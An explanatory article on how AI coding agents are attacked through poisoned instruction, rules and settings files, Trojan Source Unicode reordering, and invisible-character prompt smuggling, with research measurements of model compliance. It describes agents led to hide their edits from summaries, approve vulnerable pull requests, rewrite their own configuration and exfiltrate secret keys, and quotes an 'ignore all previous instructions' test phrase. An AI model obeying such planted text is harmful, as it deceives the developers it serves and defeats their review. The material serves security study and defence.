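# Poisoned rules, instruction and configuration files for AI coding agents

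## The files that coding agents read and trust

An AI coding agent reads a software project, edits its files and runs commands to finish a programming task described in ordinary language. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot are among the best known. These agents automatically load certain project files that contain instructions, such as which commands build the software, how the team formats its code and what to leave alone. Anyone who can change one of those files can influence what the agent does for everyone who later opens the project.

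Suppose a developer copies a project from a public site such as GitHub to her own machine and asks her agent for a simple web page. The project includes a file of coding conventions that she has never opened. One line in it is an instruction to include a script from a particular address in every web page, and the agent adds the script. Because she got the page she asked for, she has little reason to look for the added script. A 2025 demonstration called the Rules File Backdoor worked in much this way.

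### Instruction files

An instruction file is a plain-text file that an agent loads automatically as guidance. Several vendors share one format, AGENTS.md, which grew out of work on Codex, Amp, Google's Jules, Cursor and Factory. Its maintainers describe it on their website as a README for agents, written in ordinary Markdown with no required fields and containing whatever a team would tell a new colleague. They say more than 60,000 open-source projects use it.

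Other formats are each specific to one product. Anthropic's Claude Code uses `CLAUDE.md`, Google's Gemini CLI uses `GEMINI.md`, GitHub Copilot uses `.github/copilot-instructions.md`, and Cursor uses `.cursorrules` and the folder `.cursor/rules`. Researchers often use Cursor's term, "rules file", for any instruction file that sets coding conventions.

Some coding agents read instruction files named after other products. Copilot's coding agent reads CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md as well as AGENTS.md and its own formats, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2026). Claude Code began reading AGENTS.md in September 2026, according to its changelog (Anthropic, 2026). In *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) examined the loading code of 12 agents and found that the open-source agent Cline loads the rules files of two editors,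 Cursor and Windsurf. A team that checks only the file named after its own product can therefore miss a file that its agent reads.

Li and colleagues also checked what reached the model by placing random marker strings in the candidate files and intercepting each agent's requests. The roles in the second-to-last column are labels that indicate to the model how much authority a piece of text has.

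| Agent | Project instruction files | When it loads them | Role of the text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | CLAUDE.md, CLAUDE.local.md, `.claude/rules`; by default AGENTS.md only if the project has no CLAUDE.md | At launch, from the working folder upwards; in subfolders, on demand | User | Anthropic |
| Codex | AGENTS.md, AGENTS.override.md | At launch, from the working folder up to the project's boundary | User | Li and colleagues |
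| Gemini CLI | GEMINI.md | At launch, including subfolders | Usually system | Li and colleagues |
| Cline | `.clinerules`, `.cursorrules`, `.windsurfrules`, `.cursor/rules`, AGENTS.md | Again at every call to the model | System | Li and colleagues |

Claude Code loads a subfolder's CLAUDE.md on demand, once it reads or edits another file in that subfolder. The subfolder might hold somebody else's library or an unpacked download, and the developer may never have looked inside. A CLAUDE.md can also import other files, which can import further ones, up to four steps deep. Text can also go unnoticed in a long file. Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines per file, but Claude Code loads a launch-time CLAUDE.md in full if it is no larger than 4 MiB, which is far more than anyone will read through. Claude Code strips block-level HTML comments, which a Markdown preview does not display, before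 it passes the file to the model, but the comments remain if the model opens the same file with its ordinary reading tool.

A skill is a shareable folder of instructions, often with scripts, built around a file named SKILL.md. Agents load it in two stages. The name and a short description enter the model's input at the start, and the body follows only if the agent decides to use the skill. An attacker can therefore put text into the model's input through the description alone. Of the 12 agents that Li and colleagues examined, 7 give the description the highest role available.

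### Precedence, and the place of the text in the input

When two instruction files disagree, sometimes the software decides which one applies and sometimes the model does. If AGENTS.override.md exists, Codex loads it instead of the AGENTS.md in the same folder. OpenCode, another open-source agent, likewise uses AGENTS.md over CLAUDE.md. Claude Code by default loads CLAUDE.md instead of AGENTS.md when both exist, but it joins multiple CLAUDE.md files together, from the broadest in scope to the one nearest the working folder. Anthropic warns that Claude may pick arbitrarily between contradictory instructions in these files.

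The AGENTS.md website gives a simpler rule: the closest file takes precedence over other files, and the user's explicit request in the chat overrides them all. Vendors have to implement this convention, because nothing in a Markdown file can force a model to rank the file below the user.

How much weight a model gives the text depends partly on where the agent's software puts it. OpenAI's models distinguish five roles, from most to least trusted: system, for built-in instructions; developer; user; assistant, for the model's own earlier output; and tool, for the results of commands and file reads. Source code that the agent opens during a task comes back as a tool result, the least trusted role. If the same text is in AGENTS.md, Codex puts it at the level of the user's own request, and Cline puts it above that request. Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message directly after the system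 prompt.

Vendors have trained their models to favour the higher roles, so a model is more likely to follow instructions labelled with those roles, but the labels do not isolate one kind of text from another. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, stress that the developer's request, the project's files and any outside data all reach the model as one stream of tokens, the small units into which software splits text. Many agents add tags to show where a file begins and ends, but the tags are ordinary text too. Li and colleagues put imitation tags in planted text to make what followed look as if it came from a more trusted source.

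### Settings files

Settings files such as `.claude/settings.json`, `.codex/config.toml` and `.gemini/settings.json` sit in the same project, often in the same folder, but the agent's software parses them and acts on them without involving the model. A settings file can list commands that need no confirmation or set the network addresses that the agent uses. It can define a hook, which is a command that the software runs automatically at a set event, such as the start of a session. It can also declare an MCP server, a program that gives the agent extra tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol.

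Anthropic explains in its documentation that the client enforces settings whatever Claude decides, while CLAUDE.md shapes Claude's behaviour without enforcing it. The company tells developers to write a hook if something must happen every time. Hooks are also more reliable for an attacker, because a planted hook runs once the software accepts the file, whereas a model may ignore, misread or refuse a planted instruction.

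Instruction files and settings files therefore call for different evidence. Researchers who plant text in an instruction file measure how often the agent complies, and the result is specific to the model, task and wording tested. A flaw in how a product handles settings files affects only some versions, and the vendor can usually fix it with an update. The two kinds of file also need different defences, because training a model to refuse suspicious requests does not stop a malicious hook, and stricter checks on hooks do not protect the model from persuasive text.

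Instructions that the agent reads and settings that the software enforces are not always separate. In Claude Code, a skill can contain an inline command, which the software runs when the agent uses the skill, adding the output to the instructions. Text in an instruction file can also get the agent to edit its own settings, which the software then enforces. Li and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 agents they tested could rewrite their own configuration when running without step-by-step approval. The other two, Claude Code and Aider, still asked the user.

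### Prompt injection in a file made of instructions

Prompt injection is text placed in material a model reads so that the model follows the attacker instead of the user. In the familiar example, a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains an instruction telling AI systems to do something else. Such an instruction is out of place on a web page, and a filter or a cautious model can treat it as suspicious for that reason alone.

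An injected instruction doesn't stand out in an instruction file, which is supposed to contain instructions to an AI system. The AGENTS.md website encourages projects to list build and test commands and adds that agents will try to run the relevant checks before finishing. A line with an instruction to run one more script before the tests would look normal there. Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker can use neutral wording and present the extra step as, for example, a debugging aid. Whether the line is malicious depends on who wrote it and whether the project's owners wanted it there, and the text doesn't show either.

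Some planted files contain text that makes them easy to spot. In a test by NVIDIA's security team, the file included instructions to keep the agent's change out of every summary and a claim that the file took precedence over the user. Ordinary coding conventions rarely need secrecy, so a reviewer or a scanner could reasonably look for such lines. But an attacker can omit them, at a somewhat greater risk that someone notices the resulting change. The opening case's request for a script from a certain address reads like an ordinary company rule about analytics.

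### How a file gets into place, and what it is for

Copying is the simplest way for these files to enter a project. Developers import rules files, skills and starter templates from online collections, and Liu and colleagues note that publishing a skill takes little more than a Markdown file and a week-old GitHub account. A fork, a separate copy of a project under another owner's control, includes the original's instruction files and anything the new owner has added.

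A pull request, which is a proposed change to a project, can do harm before the maintainers accept or reject it. Li and colleagues set up a project in which Codex reviewed each pull request automatically and another step merged whatever it approved. Their attacker submitted a vulnerable feature together with an AGENTS.override.md file with instructions for Codex to skip one folder and the full security tests. Codex loaded the file from the proposed change, found nothing wrong and approved it. When the researchers submitted the same code without the file, Codex reported the vulnerability. The comparison is clean, but it covers only one constructed project, and the automatic merge made the consequences worse than they would be if a person made the final decision.

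An attacker can also get in through a dependency, an outside library that the project relies on, without touching the repository itself. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a library that checks whether it is running inside Codex and, if so, writes a new AGENTS.md. The developer had asked only for a different greeting in a small program, but Codex added a five-minute delay and a comment meant to stop summarising tools from mentioning it. NVIDIA concedes that an attacker in this position can already run code in the build environment. The instruction file also lets the attacker make changes through the developer's own agent.

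An agent can also download the file on its own. In another of Li and colleagues' demonstrations, the user asked Claude Code to build a personal website modelled on one she had seen. The agent downloaded the site's source archive and unpacked it in a temporary folder. When it opened a page from the archive, Claude Code found a skills folder there and loaded its contents. The agent then chose a skill that seemed relevant, and the command inside it ran.

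Attackers can use such a file in three broad ways. They can alter the code that the agent writes, as with the unwanted script and the delay. They can have the agent run commands on the developer's machine, for instance to find passwords and send them elsewhere. Or they can alter settings, so that later commands need no approval or a hostile tool server loads in the next session. Altering code needs the least access, because the developer has already asked the agent to write code. It also works despite some precautions against the other two. Liu and colleagues observe that cutting an agent off from the terminal does not fully solve the problem, since the agent can still write harmful system calls into source files that the developer runs later.

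### Auto-approve modes and trust prompts

Many agents can ask the user to confirm a command or an edit. In an auto-approve mode, the agent acts without asking each time. Developers have good reasons to want this, because an agent that stops every few seconds is barely quicker than doing the work by hand. But auto-approval also removes a chance for someone to notice a strange command.

Claude Code has moved a long way in this direction. According to Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026), new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode from 14 August. By late September, auto mode was the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. In this mode, a classifier automatically checks proposed actions and can block a command. Results from experiments on agents with neither confirmation nor a classifier therefore apply only partly to current Claude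 Code sessions.

Requiring users to confirm commands was never a strong barrier. The user in the website demonstration was approving commands by hand, but she had allowed one common program for the whole session after seeing it many times, and the planted command used only programs she had already approved. Until a fix in August 2026, part of a command could also be hidden in Claude Code's approval dialog by padding that pushed it out of sight. The padding was made of invisible characters, which are present in the text but which most software doesn't display.

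An editor or agent shows a trust prompt before it acts on the files in a newly opened folder. The prompt matters most for settings files, which can otherwise start programs immediately. However, the software may act too soon. Liu and colleagues cite a flaw in Claude Code that let a poisoned configuration file run code before the developer saw the prompt. The developer also has to decide whether to trust the whole folder, usually before reading any of it.

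Anthropic has responded in part by limiting which features a project's settings can turn on. Since August 2026, a repository's settings can no longer turn on automatic connection for remote control of a session, and since October they can no longer turn on Claude's access to the Chrome browser. Anthropic also made Claude Code list the files and ask for approval the first time a project's CLAUDE.md imports from outside the working folder. Claude Code does not show that dialog for imports from within the project, even if a stranger wrote both CLAUDE.md and the imported file.

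## Trojan Source: code that displays differently from what the compiler reads

A developer who reviews a project's files before trusting them relies on her screen to show what they contain. *Trojan Source* (Boucher and Anderson, 2023; first released in November 2021) showed that the displayed text may differ from the file's actual contents. It presented short programs that looked harmless in most editors but did something else when run. The programs used Unicode characters intended for mixing languages written in different directions. This method doesn't require a bug in the compiler, the software that turns source code into a program a machine can run.

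### Stored order and displayed order

A text file is a sequence of numbers, each standing for one character. The Unicode standard assigns these numbers and covers almost every script in use. In an English file, characters appear in the order they are stored. A line that mixes English with Arabic or Hebrew is harder to display because the scripts run in opposite directions. Software decides where each character goes by following a fixed procedure called the Unicode bidirectional algorithm.

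The algorithm's default order doesn't suit every mixed sentence, so Unicode also includes bidirectional controls, invisible characters that change the display order of nearby text. Nine of them matter for this attack.

| Controls | Effect on the text that follows | Closed by |
|---|---|---|
| LRO, RLO (overrides) | Force it to run left to right, or right to left | PDF |
| LRE, RLE (embeddings) | Suggest a direction without forcing it | PDF |
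| LRI, RLI (isolates) | Force a direction inside a block, which the surrounding text treats as one unit | PDI |
| FSI (isolate) | Same, with the direction taken from the text itself | PDI |

If a file stores RLI, a, b, c, PDI, the screen shows "c b a". Nesting isolates allows finer control. For example, a right-to-left isolate can contain two left-to-right isolates, the first holding a, b, c and the second d, e, f. Each group keeps its internal order, but the groups swap places, so the screen shows "d e f a b c". By nesting more layers, Boucher and Anderson could rearrange a line into almost any order. The effect stops at the end of the line because a newline closes any control that is still open.

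Compilers process characters in stored order, without applying the bidirectional algorithm, and most report an error if a stray control appears in the middle of the code. But most languages allow almost any character in comments, which are notes that the compiler skips, and in string literals, which are quoted text that the program handles as data. The bidirectional algorithm ignores where a comment or string ends, so a control inside a comment can move the comment's closing mark on the screen and make words inside the comment appear to be outside it. The attacker also has to make the displayed line look like valid code, since a reviewer would notice a random scramble.

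### One program, line by line

The best-known example is a few lines of C that appear to print a message only if the user is an administrator. Red Hat (2022), whose engineers work on the GCC compiler, printed one of these lines character by character. In the table below, RLO, LRI and PDI stand for the invisible characters. C comments begin with `/*` and end with `*/`.

| Line | Stored characters | Displayed line | What the compiler does |
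|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `bool isAdmin = false;` | The same | Records that the user is not an administrator |
| 2 | `/* RLO } LRI if (isAdmin) PDI LRI begin admins only */` | `/* begin admins only */ if (isAdmin) {` | Skips the line, which is all comment |
| 3 | `printf("You are an admin.\n");` | The same | Prints the message |
| 4 | `/* end admins only RLO { LRI */` | `/* end admins only */ }` | Skips the line, which is all comment |

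Most of the reordering happens in line 2. The opening `/*` comes before any control character, so it stays on the left. RLO makes the rest of the line run from right to left, which puts the next character, the brace, at the far right. Unicode mirrors brackets in right-to-left text, so `}` appears as `{`. The condition `if (isAdmin)` is in its own isolate, so its letters stay in order, but the whole condition appears to the left of the brace. A last isolate holds "begin admins only" and the closing `*/`, and appears further left, next to the opening `/*`.

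A reviewer therefore sees a short comment followed by a condition that guards the message, but the compiler treats the condition as part of a comment. Both braces are inside comments too, so neither is left unmatched and the program compiles. When it runs, it tells users who aren't administrators that they are. Here the only result is a wrong message, but the same trick could as easily remove a condition that guards a payment or a password reset.

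### Variants, and look-alike letters

Boucher and Anderson call this pattern commenting-out, because code that appears to run is really in a comment. In an early return, a real `return` command, which ends a function, appears to be part of a comment. Their Python example appears to subtract 50 from Alice's bank balance of 100, but the function ends before the subtraction, so the balance stays at 100.

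In a stretched string, text that appears to follow quoted text is inside it. In one example, a program appears to compare a user's access level with the word "user", and a comment appears after the quoted word. The comment is actually part of the quoted text, so the two never match, and the program treats an ordinary user as an administrator. "Trojan Source" acknowledges that an attacker could make the comparison fail more simply with a zero-width character, which takes up no space on the screen.

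"Trojan Source" includes working examples in C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Java, Rust, Go, Python, SQL, Bash, assembly and Solidity, a language for programs on the Ethereum blockchain. In eight of the 12 languages, an early return needs an odd-looking comment mark that an attentive reader might question, because reversing `*/` produces `/*`. Before the disclosure, only Solidity's compiler had a defence. It rejected overrides and embeddings but accepted isolates, which are enough for the attack.

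A compiler always gives the same result for the same file, so one working example proves that the attack is possible with that compiler. It doesn't show how many reviewers would miss the attack. Many editors colour comments differently from code, and some editors showed some of the examples in strange colours. The cursor can also jump when someone moves along an affected line with the arrow keys. Boucher and Anderson expected most developers to overlook such signs, but they didn't test this.

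The paper also describes an attack that uses homoglyphs, or look-alike letters. The Latin capital H and the Cyrillic letter Н look almost identical but have different code numbers. The demonstration defined two functions whose names both look like `sayHello`, one with each letter, and the program called the one a reader would not expect. An attacker could put a look-alike of a password function in a shared library, and it could leak each password before returning the correct result. The demonstration worked in ten of the 12 languages, all but assembly and Solidity, although Rust's compiler printed a warning and the tested version of GCC reported errors. This attack uses no bidirectional controls, so a scan for them will not find it.

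The public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) lists the reordering attack as CVE-2021-42574 and the look-alike attack as CVE-2021-42694.

### Nineteen organisations, and what they did

The problem affected most compilers, editors and code hosts at once, so Boucher and Anderson could compare how different organisations responded to the same report. They sent the first reports on 25 July 2021 and gave recipients 99 days before publication. They contacted 19 companies and organisations, and the US-backed coordination centre CERT/CC later added three more.

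All 19 recipients confirmed receipt, and nine committed to releasing a patch. Seven took reports through an outside platform, six through their own web form and six by email. Eleven ran programmes that pay for vulnerability reports, and five of those paid, with an average of $2,246.40. Some recipients dismissed the report quickly, which the authors noticed staff tended to do when a report didn't resemble a familiar type of flaw. Reports that named the recipient's own product worked best. A CVE number would also have helped, but the affected supplier normally requests one. The authors had to go to MITRE, the issuer of last resort, which assigned two CVE numbers on 18 October, two weeks before publication.

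MITRE issued the CVEs against the Unicode specification, but people disagreed about whether the specification was at fault. In *CVE-2021-42574*, a notice posted to a security mailing list on behalf of the Rust project, Albini (2021) called the problem a vulnerability in the Unicode specification. The edited version published on Rust's blog the same day describes it as an issue with how some tools display source code.

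A follow-up study, *Talking Trojan* (2022), used the episode to compare firms with nonprofits, and firms that handled reports themselves with those that outsourced the job. In a summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, also titled *Talking Trojan* (2022), the researchers warn that commercially sponsored bounty programmes and platforms for disclosing a flaw to many vendors at once have misaligned incentives, which could be dangerous.

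The Java team declined to change the language and said code editors should deal with the attack. The LLVM project, which makes the Clang compiler, added checks to a separate tool, clang-tidy, rather than to the compiler, because they would slow it down. The Rust and GCC projects changed their compilers. The code hosts GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket and the editors Visual Studio Code and Emacs changed what they display. "Trojan Source" reports that about half of the compiler maintainers contacted were working on patches or had promised them.

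### Scans of existing code

To check whether anyone had already used the trick, GitHub ran the Trojan Source paper's search pattern over more than a billion public commits (saved changes) from January to mid-October 2021. The pattern looked for control characters left unclosed at the end of a comment or string. It matched 7,444 commits, which corresponded to 2,096 files still public that October.

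Boucher and Anderson judged 98.8% of the results to be false alarms, including control characters at the start of file paths and badly formed strings in right-to-left languages. The rest involved similar techniques but were not clearly attacks: JavaScript deliberately made hard to read, tools for disguising file names, and a sample in a security scanner that checks for this problem. Two recipients of the confidential reports had also been trying out the technique in public. Boucher and Anderson describe no case of anyone using it to slip a vulnerability into a project.

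*Security advisory for rustc (CVE-2021-42574)* (Rust Security Response WG, 2021) reports that the Rust project searched every version of every package on crates.io, its public library, and found the control characters in five packages, none of them malicious. The two scans are good evidence that the attack was rare or absent in public code before it had a name. They don't cover private code or anything after October 2021. GitHub's scan also left out markup languages and looked only inside comments and strings, so it doesn't show whether Markdown instruction files were affected.

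### Compilers, editors and code hosts in 2026

Rust's response was the strictest. Version 1.56.1, released on the day of the disclosure, does not by default compile a file with any of the nine controls in a comment or string. Programmers who need one can write it as an escape sequence, a visible code such as `\u{202E}`, and the error message suggests the right one. According to Debian's *CVE-2021-42574*, the Linux distribution's newer releases had a fixed Rust compiler in May 2026, but an older one, bullseye, still had a vulnerable version. Debian rated the problem's urgency "unimportant".

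GCC, which compiles C, C++ and other languages, has warned about the controls since version 12 in 2022, but it still compiles the file. By default, it warns only about controls left unclosed at the end of a comment or string. The Red Hat engineer who developed the feature couldn't make sense of the first warnings during testing, because they displayed the offending line in the same misleading order. GCC's warnings now show the controls as visible codes. In March 2026, GCC's *3.9 Options to Request or Suppress Warnings* still listed the same default, along with a stricter setting that warns about every control.

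The first version of GCC's check, a patch to *libcpp*, left out some languages, including Fortran. The developers of GCC's Ada compiler added a separate warning, which de Rodat (2021), in *[Ada] Warn for bidirectional characters*, announced nine days after the disclosure. Boucher and Anderson's list of patched compilers and interpreters does not include any for Python or JavaScript, two languages that coding agents often write.

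GitHub began showing a banner on affected files the day before the paper came out. GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) advises reviewers to open the file in an editor that reveals the characters and check that they are necessary. Reviewers can ignore the banner if the use is intentional and well formed. GitHub (2025) extended the warning to hidden Unicode text in general and noted that Visual Studio Code highlights such characters by default.

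| Tool | Default treatment of bidirectional controls | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Rust compiler | Refuses to compile the file | Rust Security Response WG, 2021; Debian, 2026 |
| GCC | Warns about unclosed controls, then compiles | GCC, 2026 |
| Clang | No compiler warning; a separate tool, clang-tidy, has checks | Boucher and Anderson, 2023 |
| Java compiler | No check; the Java team leaves it to editors | Boucher and Anderson, 2023 |
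| Visual Studio Code | Highlights them | GitHub, 2025 |
| Emacs | Highlights suspicious uses | Boucher and Anderson, 2023 |
| GitHub | Shows a warning on the file | GitHub, 2021 and 2025 |
| GitLab, Bitbucket | Make them visible | Boucher and Anderson, 2023 |

If the 2023 entries still hold, a C programmer gets a warning by default from GCC but none from Clang for the same file.

The Unicode Consortium had published advice on deceptive text before 2021. The CVE entry, reproduced in Vulners' *UB:CVE-2021-42574*, cites a report on security considerations, two documents with guidance on prevention, and HL4, a rule in the bidirectional algorithm that lets software adapt the algorithm for displaying program code. An editor can therefore depart from the standard reordering and still conform to Unicode. According to Boucher and Anderson's conference slides, the Consortium later convened experts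 in programming languages, tools and security to recommend better ways of handling international text in source code and to supply code that implements them.

### Right-to-left text, and whose job the fix is

Programmers who write Arabic, Hebrew or Urdu have good reasons to use the controls, and a complete ban would inconvenience them to prevent an attack that hardly anyone had seen. Boucher and Anderson propose banning only unclosed controls. If every control closes before its comment or string ends, the reordering stays within that comment or string and cannot move any code. The line with the missing condition fails this test because both RLO and the last LRI are still open when the comment ends. GCC applies the same rule by default.

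*b4* (Ryabitsev, 2021), a tool that Linux kernel developers use to handle patches, takes another approach. It warns about a bidirectional control character only if the line contains no letters from a right-to-left script. This avoids warnings about genuine Arabic and Hebrew text, but an attacker could presumably evade the check by adding a Hebrew letter to the line. A project that needs no such text can be stricter. A developer of Git proposed an automatic check that rejects these characters, arguing that Git's own code is very unlikely to need them.

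People learn to ignore warnings that are often false. The first version of GCC's warning also flagged escape sequences, which anyone can see in the file. In GCC's *Bug 104030*, the developers accepted that this was overzealous and made that check optional. In the GitHub scan, 98.8% of matches were false alarms, but the pattern matched fewer than eight commits in a million, so most developers would seldom see a warning of any kind. The researchers suspect that faulty programming tools, which their makers could correct, caused most of the false alarms.

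People also disagreed about whether compilers should do this at all. Opponents say that a compiler's job is to compile, and that separate checking tools, called linters, can look for deceptive text without slowing it down. Boucher and Anderson reply that C compilers already warn by default about the unsafe function `gets`, and that a default in the compiler protects people who would never install a linter. I think they have the better argument for source code, because a compiler checks the file no matter who reviewed it, while an editor's highlighting helps only people who read the file in that editor. But a compiler's check comes after the review and covers only the files the compiler processes.

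Look-alike letters are harder to deal with automatically. The Red Hat engineer wrote a trial warning for GCC 12 but left it out of the release, unable to decide when it should appear. Comparing every name in a program would rule out many one-letter names, because many single letters have look-alikes in Unicode. Comparing only names used in the same part of the program might miss some attacks.

### From compilers to models

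Instruction files can also display differently from how they are stored. An editor that applies the bidirectional algorithm to AGENTS.md can show a reviewer a sentence in one order while the agent's software loads it in another. The controls also survive copying and pasting in most browsers, editors and operating systems, so a developer who pastes rules from a website may copy the controls too. Compiler fixes don't help because no compiler processes AGENTS.md, but warnings in editors and on code hosts still do, since they don't depend on the programming language. The Rust Security Response WG told developers with files in other formats to search for the nine controls themselves, and the same search works on an instruction file.

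An attacker has more freedom in an instruction file than in source code. Source code has to follow the compiler's grammar, so bidirectional control characters must sit in comments and strings, and the stored line must be valid code. Markdown prose can contain these characters anywhere without causing a syntax error. The attacker also has less need to rearrange visible words, because tag characters, which are normally invisible copies of the ordinary alphabet, can hold a whole sentence that the reviewer never sees.

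The C program depends on the compiler skipping everything between the comment marks. A model has no such rule, so text in a comment can influence it like any other text it receives. An attacker can therefore try to steer a coding agent by writing an instruction in a comment.

The effect of planted text is also much less certain, because a model may not act on it, whereas the compiler skips the hidden condition every time. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Trojan Source* recounts that the attack grew out of earlier work by the same researchers, who had used bidirectional controls and look-alike letters to disrupt machine translation and toxic-content filters. Characters that confuse a model could also spoil a planted instruction, since the attacker needs the model to understand it.

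## Tests of whether models read invisible characters

Tag characters and some other invisible characters can spell out a message, unlike the bidirectional controls in Trojan Source, which can only rearrange text already in a file. An instruction hidden this way works only if the characters reach the model and the model decodes and follows the instruction. Researchers have tested this since 2024, and their results vary widely between models.

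### Three encodings

Unicode writes each character's number in hexadecimal after "U+". Tag characters mirror ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation, with E0000 added to each number. A capital R is U+0052, so its tag counterpart is U+E0052. Their original purpose was to mark the language of a passage, and some flag emoji still need them. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* explains that the flag of England is a black flag followed by tag letters for "gbeng" and a closing tag. Software that doesn't support tag characters displays nothing for them.

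Zero-width binary needs only two characters, one for 0 and one for 1, with eight of them encoding each ASCII character. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) uses the zero-width space (U+200B) for 0 and the zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) for 1, so the 12 characters of "Reply VIOLET" become 96. There is no standard version, so a model that detects such characters still has to infer which one means 0. Promptfoo's *Invisible Unicode Threats* uses the zero-width space to mark the start of the message and the non-joiner for 0. *Sneaky Bits*, from researcher Johann Rehberger's security blog Embrace The Red, uses two invisible mathematical symbols instead.

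Variation selectors are 256 characters that choose between versions of the preceding character, such as a black-and-white or a coloured emoji. Butler (2025), in *Smuggling arbitrary data through an emoji*, showed that each selector can carry one byte, because a byte also has 256 possible values, and that a long string of selectors can follow a single emoji or letter. Under the Unicode standard, software is supposed to preserve selectors it doesn't understand, so they usually survive copying and pasting. *Peek a Boo 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026), by the security company FireTail, warns that an audit log may record only an ordinary emoji, which would leave a security team unable to explain why a model ran a hidden command.

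| Encoding | The letter R | Invisible characters in a 12-character message |
|---|---|---|
| Tag characters | U+E0052 | 12 |
| Zero-width binary (Graves's version) | 01010010, with U+200B for each 0 and U+200C for each 1 | 96 |
| Variation selectors (Butler's version) | U+E0142 | 12 |

### Why the model receives what the screen omits

A program that displays text draws nothing for invisible characters. A model's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, converts the stored characters into numbers regardless of how they look.

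In *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran all 256 variation selectors through six tokenizers. GPT-4's tokenizer turned 92% of them into four tokens each, and Llama 3.1's turned 91% into three each. In the paper's examples, different selectors produce different tokens, so the model has enough information to tell them apart.

Tag characters are easier for a model to interpret. Each takes four bytes in a file, and the last two bytes follow the order of ASCII, so tag characters map onto ordinary letters in a regular way. Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool* suggests that models learned this mapping from tag characters in their training data, which is plausible but is an outsider's guess.

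According to Embrace The Red, many models read tag characters directly, but the other encodings tend to need decoding instructions or a tool that runs code. Butler also found that models did not seem to try decoding variation selectors on their own, although Gemini 2 Flash with a code interpreter solved one example in seven seconds.

Riley Goodside, a security researcher, gave the first public demonstration with tag characters on 11 January 2024. He pasted ordinary-looking text into ChatGPT, and the tag characters hidden in it made ChatGPT generate an image. Another user soon showed that Grok was affected too. In August 2024, Rehberger used tag characters in an attack that leaked data from Microsoft Copilot. Cisco's *Understanding and Mitigating Unicode Tag Prompt Injection*, first published by Robust Intelligence (2024) in March, found little sign that anyone except researchers was using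 the technique.

### Reverse CAPTCHA

Graves set out to measure how often models follow hidden text, since a single demonstration shows only that a model can. The test reverses an ordinary CAPTCHA, a puzzle that people can solve and machines can't, by giving the machine text that people can't see.

Graves wrote 30 trivia questions, each with a correct answer and a hidden instruction to give a different one. He hid the instruction either in tag characters or in zero-width binary, and varied how much the model knew about it:

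- no hint at all;
- a note in the system prompt that certain characters were present and encoded an instruction;
- the full rules for decoding them;
- the full rules, with a hidden instruction that also told the model to ignore all previous ones.

Each question had nine versions, eight combining two encodings with four levels and one control with no hidden text, for a total of 270 cases. Graves ran them on two OpenAI models and three Anthropic models, with and without a tool for running Python code, and usually repeated each case three times, producing 8,308 outputs. An output counted as compliance only if it contained the hidden answer and left out the correct one.

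In the table below, the two middle columns combine results for both encodings, and the last two combine results for runs with and without the tool. All four columns combine results for all hint levels.

| Model | Without Python | With Python | Zero-width binary | Tag characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 18.2% | 43.3% |
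| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 20.6% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

The tool made a large difference because the characters are much easier to decode with code than to read directly. Models that complied typically wrote a few lines of Python to convert the characters back into letters. Coding agents can usually run code, so the column with Python is closer to their situation. An attentive user could also see such a script in the agent's log.

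Most of this compliance depended on the hints. With neither hints nor Python, no model complied in more than 1.1% of cases. With Python but no hints, the rates ranged from 0 to 11%. Claude Opus 4 followed instructions written in tag characters in every case when it had Python and either the full rules or a note about the characters.

An attacker who plants hidden text in a project doesn't normally control the agent's system prompt, where Graves put the hints. The attacker could write decoding rules in the visible part of an instruction file, but a reviewer could see them there. Graves accepts this limit and treats the hinted results as a measure of what a model can decode when asked. The unhinted results measure how readily a model obeys hidden text without hints, so they are the relevant ones for an ordinary poisoned file. A rate of up to 11% could still matter to an attacker whose file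 reaches thousands of developers.

Even with no hidden text, the grading program marked only 62% to 90% of answers correct, depending on the model and the tool. Graves attributes the lower scores with Python to long answers that the program failed to match. The program may have missed some compliance for the same reason.

Graves also reports that adding "ignore all previous instructions" reduced compliance in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.2 but raised it in Claude Sonnet 4, from 43.7% to 59.6%. The added wording may not have caused Sonnet's increase. The overall rates imply that the 43.7% figure includes cases with no hint or only a partial one, while every case with the adversarial wording came with the full decoding rules. Sonnet could have complied more often because it had better decoding instructions. This difference makes the reductions in the other two models more convincing, since they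 complied less despite having more help.

### Agents and chatbots that obeyed without hints

Some products did follow hidden text without being told how to read it. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* describes an attack on Amp, a coding agent made by Sourcegraph. Instructions written in tag characters got the agent to search for a secret key in the developer's environment, put it into a web address and load that address, which sent the key to the attacker. The attack was more reliable with a visible phrase telling the agent to act immediately. The phrase didn't explain how to decode the hidden text, but it did prompt the model to look for something to do. Rehberger wasn't sure which model Amp used and didn't give a success rate.

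Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026) provide more systematic evidence in *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*. They wanted to catch students who paste an assignment into a chatbot and hand in the reply. They used tag characters to add a message to the assignment, with instructions to begin the reply with a reminder about academic honesty and end it with a fixed code. They gave each model four assignments, three times each, with no hints or system prompt, and counted how often the code appeared.

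| Model | Tested | Response to the hidden message |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3, 3.5 and 4 | By July 2026 | Followed it every time |
| GPT-4, 4o and 4 Turbo | By July 2026 | Followed it every time |
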